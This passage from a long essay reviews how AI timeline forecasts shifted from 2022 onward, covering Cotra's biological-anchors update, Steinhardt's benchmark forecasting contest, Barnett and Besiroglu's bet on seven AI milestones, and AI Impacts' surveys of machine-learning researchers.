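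That is as large as Cotra's entire change. She listed three reasons she considered more important, so she can't have applied all of them at full strength, or her median would have ended up well before 2040. Alexander also wrote, in a passage collected on the index page *Ajeya Cotra*, that her update came partly from reading Davidson's work and finding it convincing, and partly from other considerations.

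**Scaling.** Cotra had assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would produce a transformative model if developers gave them enough computation and data. Those methods could have stopped improving with scale over the next two years but didn't, which made her modestly more confident. Models like PaLM and Gato are relevant here, though she named neither as a reason. They could have only a small effect on her forecast because she already expected scaling to succeed. Raising the 80% to 90%, with everything else unchanged, would lift her forecast for 2036 from 15% to only 17%.

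**Benchmarks.** Cotra's method was of very little use for predicting what AI could do in the next year or two. She illustrated the problem by asking "How good at coding would a mouse be" if people had bred it for coding over millennia. She therefore deferred to professional forecasters on near-term progress, but they had underestimated it in a contest about four benchmarks. She did not know how much this should change her view, but suspected it might warrant a bigger change than she had made. The commenter who had stressed computation replied that two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, accounted for most of the surprise, and that the record scores on both came from fairly familiar techniques and a great deal of computing power.

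**Cheaper computation.** Cotra found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had assumed an ageing chip, the public rental price and poor use of the chip's capacity. The corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or almost ten. At her rate of one halving every two and a half years, prices would take eight years to fall that far. Her median moves by less than that because algorithms were also improving and budgets were growing. If algorithms double in efficiency every two years, the correction moves her median three to four years earlier with flat budgets, and less than two years earlier with fast-growing ones. Either way, it is a sizeable part of her ten-year update.

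Cotra did not say how much of the ten-year reduction each reason accounted for. But she listed the reasons that depend on AI results fifth and sixth, and called one modest and the other uncertain.

### Reasons for a later date

Chinchilla was the only model from that spring that Cotra treated as a specific piece of evidence, and it pushed her timeline later. She had assumed that the data needed to train a network of *N* parameters grows as *N*⁰·⁸, but DeepMind had found that it should grow as *N*. Scaling a network from GPT-3's size to one 57 times larger, about 10 trillion parameters, multiplies the data needed by 25 under the old rule and by 57 under the new one. A brain-sized model would therefore cost more to train than she had thought.

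Readers were baffled that DeepMind's finding could make AI arrive later, since it reduced the compute needed to reach any given level of performance and developers could always go on using the old recipe. One of them worked out that the new recipe still increases the compute needed to train a network of a given size, because it uses more data per parameter. Cotra's method fixes the network's size because it bases it on the brain.

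Another reader thought Chinchilla undermined that starting point. An animal can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or by having faster neurons, so brains may have evolved to be too big for the amount they learn. An AI company can collect more text, so it might be able to match a person with a network much smaller than a brain. Others disagreed because people learn language from far less text than any language model does.

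A reader pointed out that text might run short, because Cotra's median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points and one estimate put all publicly available text at 3.2 trillion tokens. Recordings, video and human feedback could fill some of the gap.

Cotra's other reason for lengthening her timeline was slow commercial progress. She had earlier said she didn't expect several generations of successors to GPT-3 before people had found significant uses for GPT-3 itself. Two years later, she was surprised that so few products did more than amuse people. She had in mind assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, and a coding tool that excited programmers more than OpenAI's Codex did. Either language models were less capable than they looked, or turning a capable model into a useful product was harder than she had believed. One reader blamed the caution of large companies,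 which feared that a badly behaved chatbot might cause a scandal.

She judged all of this much weaker than the case for an earlier date. She also still rejected some ideas often associated with short timelines. She didn't expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would make AI suddenly general, and she thought there was only about a 15% chance that training the first transformative system would cost less than $10 billion. A reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research was such a core. Cotra said no, because coding models were already taking over small parts of the work and would take over larger ones, perhaps quickly, but without a moment when everything "snaps into place".

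Another reader pointed out that Cotra's model left out regulation. The reader argued that governments had tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and that chip factories are so few and expensive that governments could police them too. A twenty-year delay would matter more than anything on her list. Someone else replied that politicians would probably not act until AGI had arrived. Cotra's forecast is best read as assuming that no one deliberately slows AI development.

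### Gradual change, and the company she kept

Cotra called the post "a catalog of fairly gradual changes to my thinking over the last two years". She wrote that no sharp change had prompted it, and that it seemed a good time to take stock because a couple of people had asked about her views.

Cotra was unusually frank about what might have distorted her judgement. She had a reason to revise her forecast too little, because a larger revision would make the original look less reasonable. She would also get credit for holding back if the original turned out to be right.

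Other pressures pushed her towards shorter timelines. Most of her friends and colleagues already had a gut feeling that AI was coming soon, which helped many of them, and her, to justify devoting their careers to it. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought almost everybody outside her circle, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would have called them too short. She noticed that she wasn't very curious about what those people would say. She also spent much more time imagining worlds where things moved fast than ones where they moved slowly.

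> *

a real, live possibility that the world as we know it is radically upended*

The conclusion Cotra trusted most, more than any of her numbers, was that the timeline was short enough to affect ordinary plans. She suspected that her new median was close to that of the people she spent most time with. Some of them had also shaped the argument. Christiano, whom Astral Codex Ten described as her fiancé, had helped with the 2020 report and with the idea of a lower bar. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

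### How the method held up

In February 2026, Alexander looked back at biological anchors and no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He still thought Cotra had been right about a great deal. AI had improved mainly because companies used more computation, as she had assumed, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she had made a large mistake about algorithms. Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI.

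| Growth per year | Cotra's expectation | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

These differences compound over the gap between GPT-3 and AGI, which Alexander puts at around twelve orders of magnitude. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 22 years, and 10.7-fold would close it in 12. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model and got an estimate of 2030 for AGI.

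Cotra admitted in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that nobody has built. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the study itself was misleading, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the savings, while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

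None of Cotra's seven reasons in 2022 directly raises her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, though the one about investment would raise it indirectly. A reader of the post asked about this, having heard that efficiency was doubling every year. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also argued that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, and that she should have treated such quantities as uncertain instead of giving each a single value. Cotra's 2022 forecast therefore moved in the right direction but left her biggest error, the rate of algorithmic progress, mostly uncorrected.

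*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the bio anchors method is itself flawed, not just one of its numbers. In its account, rough estimates work when each guess is slightly wrong in a random direction, so five guesses that are each off by a factor of two usually give an answer within a factor of five. But averaging doesn't help if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the question. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which is computation done by nematode worms. Alexander had replied to this kind of complaint that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. His reply supports the result more than it supports the averaging, which by his account made almost no difference.

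The two essays also disagree about whether AI development had changed direction since 2020. From 2024, companies got better results by letting models reason at length before answering. The critical essay treats this as the sort of shift Yudkowsky had warned would upset any forecast based on training computation. Alexander thought the shift was real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

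Kokotajlo's experience shows how much the method's results depend on who uses it. He had called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and he recalled getting a median of about 2030 after changing the numbers he disagreed with in her spreadsheet. A critic said the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 and asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored and cited the work, more than he blamed Cotra. Someone answered that the report had moved many people in the right direction, since some effective altruists had even longer timelines at the time.

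Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project have kept Cotra's idea of effective computation and dropped the biology. Their model estimates how much is needed from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds evidence from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. The milestone is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it, which is close to the lower bar Cotra adopted in 2022.

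Her timelines have kept getting shorter. In the late 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch said 40. In January 2026, by which time she had joined METR, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Within two months she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), because her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

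## Three outside checks: a forecasting contest, a wager and a survey

Most of the people whose views changed in 2022 had been thinking about dangerous AI for years, and many of them were friends or colleagues. Three other sources from the same year are less affected by this prior concern and these personal ties. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had paid professional forecasters to predict AI test scores a year in advance. Barnett and his fellow forecaster Tamay Besiroglu had staked money on slow progress. AI Impacts, a small research group, asked hundreds of machine-learning researchers when they expected human-level AI and how badly it might turn out. All three sources are relevant to timelines, but only the survey covered catastrophe.

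### The contest

Steinhardt's contest ran from August to the end of September 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters took part. As he explained in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), they predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for every answer, so he could check their confidence as well as their best guesses.

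Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and MMLU is the 57-subject exam on which Chinchilla did so well. The other two test vision. In Something Something v2, a program must recognise what is happening in short videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10 it must name the objects in small pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Difference in points |
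|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters were close on both vision tests and badly wrong on both language tests. The MATH and MMLU scores fell outside their 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If their intervals had been sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%. The results weren't fully independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would probably miss on both language tests. The finding is therefore specifically that language models, rather than AI in general, had improved much faster than the forecasters expected.

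The forecasters' expectations had nothing to do with doom, since nobody had asked them about AGI, they were paid more for being accurate, and they had made their forecasts before any of the spring's models existed. Steinhardt wasn't an alarmist either. One reader remembered him arguing at a meeting that AGI was 80 years away, and asked whether he still thought so.

In August 2021 the best score on MATH, a dataset created by Steinhardt's group, was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected a little over 50% by 2025. Most people would score below 50%. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the forecast for 2025 was far more optimistic than he would have been. Models reached the predicted level about three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

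### How Minerva got half the answers right

Chinchilla set the MMLU record in March. Minerva set the MATH record; Google announced it on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt said he had heard the timing was a coincidence. If Google had waited another day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics.

Google's researchers made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas intact. Like the models in the earlier reasoning experiments, it wrote out its steps before answering. The researchers also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer.

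That last step helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 35 of 100 attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than ten times. Any one attempt would probably be wrong, but the correct answer would be the most common, so a vote would select it.

| System | MATH score |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, same size, one attempt | 33.6% |
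| Minerva, same size, most common answer | 50.3% |

The network was the same size in all three rows. Most of the improvement over PaLM came from better training material, and most of the rest from the voting. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% in a single attempt, which was above the forecast. So the forecasters' mistake was more about how well a model of a given size could do mathematics than about how large models would become. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had misjudged this too. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would take new algorithms as well as scale.

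Minerva came out almost three months after "Death With Dignity" and more than three weeks after "AGI Ruin", so it can't have prompted either. By 1 April people could already see that the forecasters had underestimated progress on MMLU, but Minerva's much larger surprise came early enough to influence only the later statements, including Cotra's August post, which cited the contest.

### Whether the forecasters were just bad at it

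The forecasts may have been poor because events were surprising or because the forecasters didn't try very hard, and Steinhardt took the second possibility seriously. He had offered $5,000 per benchmark to cover all four years, or about $80 per person per benchmark and $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, and its users mostly forecast geopolitics.

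Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record, had published his predictions, and the MATH score was even less likely under his forecast than under the group's. Lifland said he would have put more weight on high scores if the software had let him combine several distributions, but that 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. He thought the software's limits mattered more for MMLU, where a wider range might have included the result.

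Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They used different software, which did not limit the spread of their forecast. They predicted the MATH score for 2026 and gave roughly a three-in-four chance that it would be lower than the score Minerva had already reached in 2022.

This rules out stinginess and bad software as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were reasonable. One reader pointed out that when the contest began, people had tried hardly any models on MATH, so a low score might only have meant that nobody had made much effort. Scores on new benchmarks can rise very quickly. On LAMBADA, a reading test, they went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted thinking of this only afterwards, but said forecasters should have given even a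 score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse still. He had no recorded predictions to prove it. His evidence was his own predictions, his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and a person who had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He invited researchers who wanted to "defend their honor" to register forecasts for the following year. He checked those results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) and thought AI experts had done pretty well, contrary to his impression the year before.

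### From a test score to a timeline

One reader wrote that Steinhardt's report had made them "more doomy about AI risk than any other LW post" that year, though perhaps for no particularly good reason. LessWrong had also published "AGI Ruin" that year. The reader was disturbed that careful people had given something a tiny chance and it had then happened.

The contest shows that the new models can't be ignored on the grounds that everybody had expected them. Hypermind's forecasters had given a MATH score this high less than a 5% chance, so unlike Ana in the earlier example, they had room for a large update. But like Cleo, they might still think the result had no bearing on AGI. The contest can't settle that, because nobody asked the forecasters how a MATH score relates to an AI that can run a company or take over the world.

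A mathematician who hoped the profession would last at least another decade was surprised that Metaculus's public forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had barely shifted. Another reader replied that it had moved from ten years away to seven. Even seven years was too long, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, three years after the exchange.

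Steinhardt drew a more worrying conclusion from the one benchmark that fell short. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures whether a system keeps working when someone tries to fool it, which is closer to a safety property than to a skill. If skills improve faster than expected and reliability more slowly, the danger could grow even if AGI is no nearer. But a 3.8-point shortfall on one set of small pictures is weak evidence for that, and far fewer people were competing to improve that score than to build better language models.

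### The terms of the bet

The MATH score was one of the conditions in the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu had offered on 9 April in reply to the "fire alarm" post. They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. Barnett later reviewed each condition and decided that he had chosen most of them badly.

| Event | What Barnett thought of it later |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% in every MMLU subject | The existing trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
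| A single training run uses more than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Spending would get there if the trend of doubling every six months continued for 3.5 years |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Faulty programs could pass the test's checks |
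| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably at nearly human speed | Still a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good, and 100,000 miles isn't very far |

They offered two versions of the bet. The first had a deadline of 1 January 2026 and equal stakes. The second had a deadline of 1 January 2030 and required the taker to stake three times as much as they did. Several readers said they would accept, and Barnett recorded two bets. Tomás B. put $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

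Betting against any two of seven events is riskier than it sounds. If each event had an independent 25% chance of happening by 2026, at least two would happen 56% of the time, and Barnett and Besiroglu should have expected to lose the even-odds bet. The events weren't independent, since a model good at MATH will probably be good at MMLU too, and that lowers the chance of two or more happening. But someone who thought each event unlikely could still have been wise to take the other side.

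Soon after making the 2030 bet, Barnett said he had a less than even chance of winning it. This was consistent with the terms, because at three-to-one odds he needed only a 25% chance to break even. He also denied that offering such odds meant he secretly had short timelines, because he saw a gap between test scores and economic change.

### Winnings that a pessimist can't spend

Readers immediately raised the usual objection to bets on doomsday, that someone who thinks AGI will soon kill everyone has little use for $500 in 2030. One critic complained that people with long timelines could look calm and virtuous by offering such bets, while "money is worth nothing to the dead". Even a winner who survived would have waited almost eight years for a 33% return, or less than 4% a year.

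The size of the problem depends on how much a winner can still do with the money. Write *q* for the taker's probability that at least two of the events happen, and *v* for the value of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar in a world where they don't. The even bet is worth taking only if

*q* > 1/(1 + *v*),

and the 2030 bet only if

*q* > 3/(3 + *v*).

| Value of a winner's dollar | Confidence needed for the 2026 bet | Confidence needed for the 2030 bet |
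|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 75% |
| $0.50 | 67% | 86% |
| $0.10 | 91% | 97% |

A person who expects to be dead or living in an unrecognisable world therefore needs to be almost certain before accepting the bet. Several readers suggested that the sceptic should pay first, as Caplan had done with Yudkowsky. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a milder remedy, a series of two-year contracts that would settle along the way.

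Helm-Burger wasn't troubled by the objection. He wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously, and he was betting only on "frightening progress" towards a runaway AI, not on the runaway itself. That is a good answer for this bet, because all seven events fall well short of AGI. People could still need money after a computer won a mathematics medal.

Another complaint was that the bet didn't contradict the post it answered. The "fire alarm" post had put the chance of crunch time at more than 30%, and a person can believe that without being 50% sure of two particular events by 2026. Barnett replied that the events were so much easier than AGI that anyone who gave AGI 30% should give them much more. The withdrawn post's author partly agreed. He thought AI would probably meet the MMLU and APPS targets in the world he imagined, and might meet the mathematics one, but he expected it to become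 dangerously good at writing software without learning to drive or handle dishes.

For these reasons, the small number of takers is poor evidence that people on LessWrong didn't mean what they said. One reader later wondered whether it reflected a gap between what people believed and what they talked about. Barnett thought instead that hardly anyone, including him, had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were.

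### Barnett changes his mind

Minerva prompted him to download MATH and read the problems themselves, instead of the hand-picked ones he had seen in blog posts. He found that many needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. He also noticed that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it didn't reflect what the best models of 2021 could do. He lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those probabilities both bets were exactly fair, so he no longer had the advantage he thought he had in April.

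Barnett's AGI median moved by only a few years. He said he had learned that the dataset was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The person he was arguing with replied that if a little extra training and better prompting could raise the score that far, existing models had been able to do much more than anybody had noticed, and Barnett should shorten his timelines a lot. This person offered to replace MATH with something harder, but Barnett declined, saying he had been careless enough the first time.

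By the end of the year he had come round to something like his opponent's view. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), which he published on 5 December, he listed his reasons in order:

1. Language models had fewer obstacles to human-level reasoning than he had believed.
2. He had built a statistical model of when transformative AI would arrive, and its median was 2037.
3. He had thought more about AI speeding up its own development.
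4. He had underestimated the benefits of scaling, and how soon companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
5. Almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines.

He also expected less from regulation, which he now thought would delay AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. His new median for transformative AI was 2047, and he thought the single most likely year was about 2035. The median was so much later because he saw many more ways for AI to arrive late than very early. These included wars, coordinated delays and a 15% chance that his whole picture was wrong. If nothing like that happened, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

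He later said that his median had been around 2070 two years before. It had therefore moved by about 23 years, more than twice as far as Cotra's, and he had publicly bet the other way. He also said that his date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved only from 2030 to 2025. He defined transformative AI much as Cotra did, and stressed that AI could become dangerous well before it transformed the economy.

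Barnett's first reason was that using ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, changed his mind about language models. He had thought they would lose track in a long chain of reasoning, where one misunderstanding can spoil everything after it. He attributed the change to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to any major advance in the underlying model. He had tried GPT-3 earlier and got incoherent replies, apparently because he wasn't good at writing prompts. In the comments, he said this was a stronger update than almost anything else he had seen from a language model.

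If he was right, much of the evidence had been available since 2020, and he updated in 2022 because somebody had made it easy to see. Readers weren't sure he was right. One had given the earlier model simple puzzles, such as whether a window would still break if only one of two boys had thrown a rock. It answered wrongly about half the time, and ChatGPT did better. Another reader later ran two of the puzzles, too few to settle the matter, on several versions and found that the older models and one of the newer ones all got the same puzzle right and the other wrong.

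The fifth reason deserves the most suspicion. Other people's judgement is worth learning from if they have looked at the evidence themselves, but if Cotra changes her view partly because of the people around her, and Barnett partly because of people like Cotra, the same evidence gets counted several times. Barnett said he had allowed for this bandwagon effect and still thought the update was substantial. The exceptions he noticed were mostly people who already expected AI within five to fifteen years, which makes sense if the new models had merely met their expectations. Another exception, the economist Robin Hanson, had long timelines.

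So did a reader who asked in the comments how many such people were left, and who thought there was a significant chance that AGI would never arrive. Kokotajlo asked him what he disagreed with in "What 2026 looks like". The reader thought most of it was sane, but he said Kokotajlo had dismissed serious obstacles, such as getting a system to behave coherently for long periods. He said 2022 was nearly over and he still couldn't get a GPT model to buy him a USB stick online. Kokotajlo replied that he had never predicted that for 2022, but expected it to work by 2024. The reader had seen the same models as Barnett and had used ChatGPT, but he hadn't changed his mind.

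### Two early concessions

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, people at once began telling Barnett, prematurely, that he had lost the bet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the condition required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and OpenAI had published only the average. Someone else thought the British government might have settled the bet by setting aside £900 million for a supercomputer. Barnett explained that the relevant condition was about the cost of one training run, not of a machine.

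He conceded two days later anyway. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he thought he very probably would, and that if he won it would be on a technicality. He also didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both paid, and Helm-Burger promised to spend his winnings on equipment for AI safety research, though he reserved the right to return the money if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

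They were right to concede. A reader who later reviewed the list noted that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not yet the ones for a dishwashing robot and a self-driving Tesla. This is close to the split that the "fire alarm" post predicted. It also supports what Barnett said about the dishwashing condition, the only one he still defended.

Some people thought the concession proved more than that. One argued that the bet had tested the claim that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029, and that Barnett should now accept the claim. Barnett replied that high scores and a transformed world were still different things. That was a fair reply, because he had said the same before he lost. But if reaching 2026 with at most one of the seven events would have counted against short timelines, then several of them happening early must count at least a little in favour.

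### What machine-learning researchers expected

Barnett thought almost everyone was updating, but he was mostly describing people who wrote about AI timelines. Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts surveyed a much wider group, contacting about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%.

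The survey's central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a combined forecast of a 50% chance of such machines by 2059, assuming no major disaster interrupts science. The corresponding date in a similar 2016 survey was 2061.

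AI Impacts described this as a timeline about eight years shorter, since the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had passed between 2016 and 2022, so the forecast date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059. Cotra's forecast had moved by ten years over a two-year period.

By the time the survey began, all of that spring's models except Minerva had come out. The respondents built such systems for a living, yet as a group they had barely changed their forecast since before the transformer was invented. If Steinhardt was right that most researchers would have underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU even more than his forecasters did, they had more to learn from the 2022 results than the forecasters had. Either they hadn't taken in the results by that summer, or they thought, like Cleo, that the results had little to do with machines that can do everything.

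Nobody asked the same questions in 2021, so if researchers had moved their dates later for a few years and then earlier again that spring, the survey would show almost no change. A different team ran a survey in 2019, but it reworded so many of the questions that AI Impacts warned against comparing the answers. Most of the people who answered in 2022 also had not answered in 2016.

The 2059 date is also not an expert consensus on when AI will change the world. Researchers give much later dates when asked about automating every occupation rather than every task, although a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. The typical respondent also saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. The survey could therefore support both a forum writer worried about the early 2030s and a sceptic who expected nothing before 2050.

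The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was also 5% in 2016. Yudkowsky's estimate had risen steeply over roughly the same period.

That median is sensitive to small changes in the answers. People answering such questions favor round numbers and seldom write 6% or 7%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. If another 3% of respondents had done so, the median would have jumped to 10%, and headlines would have reported that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled. An unchanged median therefore rules out a large shift among researchers in the middle, but many of the others could have become more worried without affecting it.

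### The field moves a year later

The next survey, in 2023, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at a wider range of leading venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this a 13-year shift because it counts the 2022 result as 2060. The date for automating every occupation also moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116.

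| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

The forum writers and the wider field therefore both moved their forecasts by ten years or more, but the field did so about a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. One explanation is that people who read every new paper with AGI in mind noticed in spring 2022 what their colleagues noticed only once they could talk to a model. Barnett's experience fits that, since he too recognized what GPT-3 could do only after ChatGPT. The other explanation is that the later models were stronger evidence, and the forum writers had reached the right conclusion without enough evidence. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and the change in venues may account for some of the shift.

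The researchers now expected human-level AI 12 or 13 years sooner, but they weren't noticeably more worried about it. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported that their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, based on 2,704 responses. The mean was 9%, pulled up by a minority who gave much higher figures. Shorter timelines may not have made them more afraid because most of them don't share the view in the September 2022 essay that safety depends mainly on having enough time.

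The 2023 survey is the latest in this series with published results. The full paper appeared in a journal in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and AI Impacts' *FAQ* that month still listed the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon".

Newer surveys ask different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that they saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the summary had misreported the question, which had asked the experts how many of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of events. That kind of forecast can differ from the probability that the scenario will happen.

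A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Most did not name extinction, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still worry more about things that are already happening.

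In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. They could give that answer without having come to share MIRI's view of the odds, because for many people a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would be reason enough.
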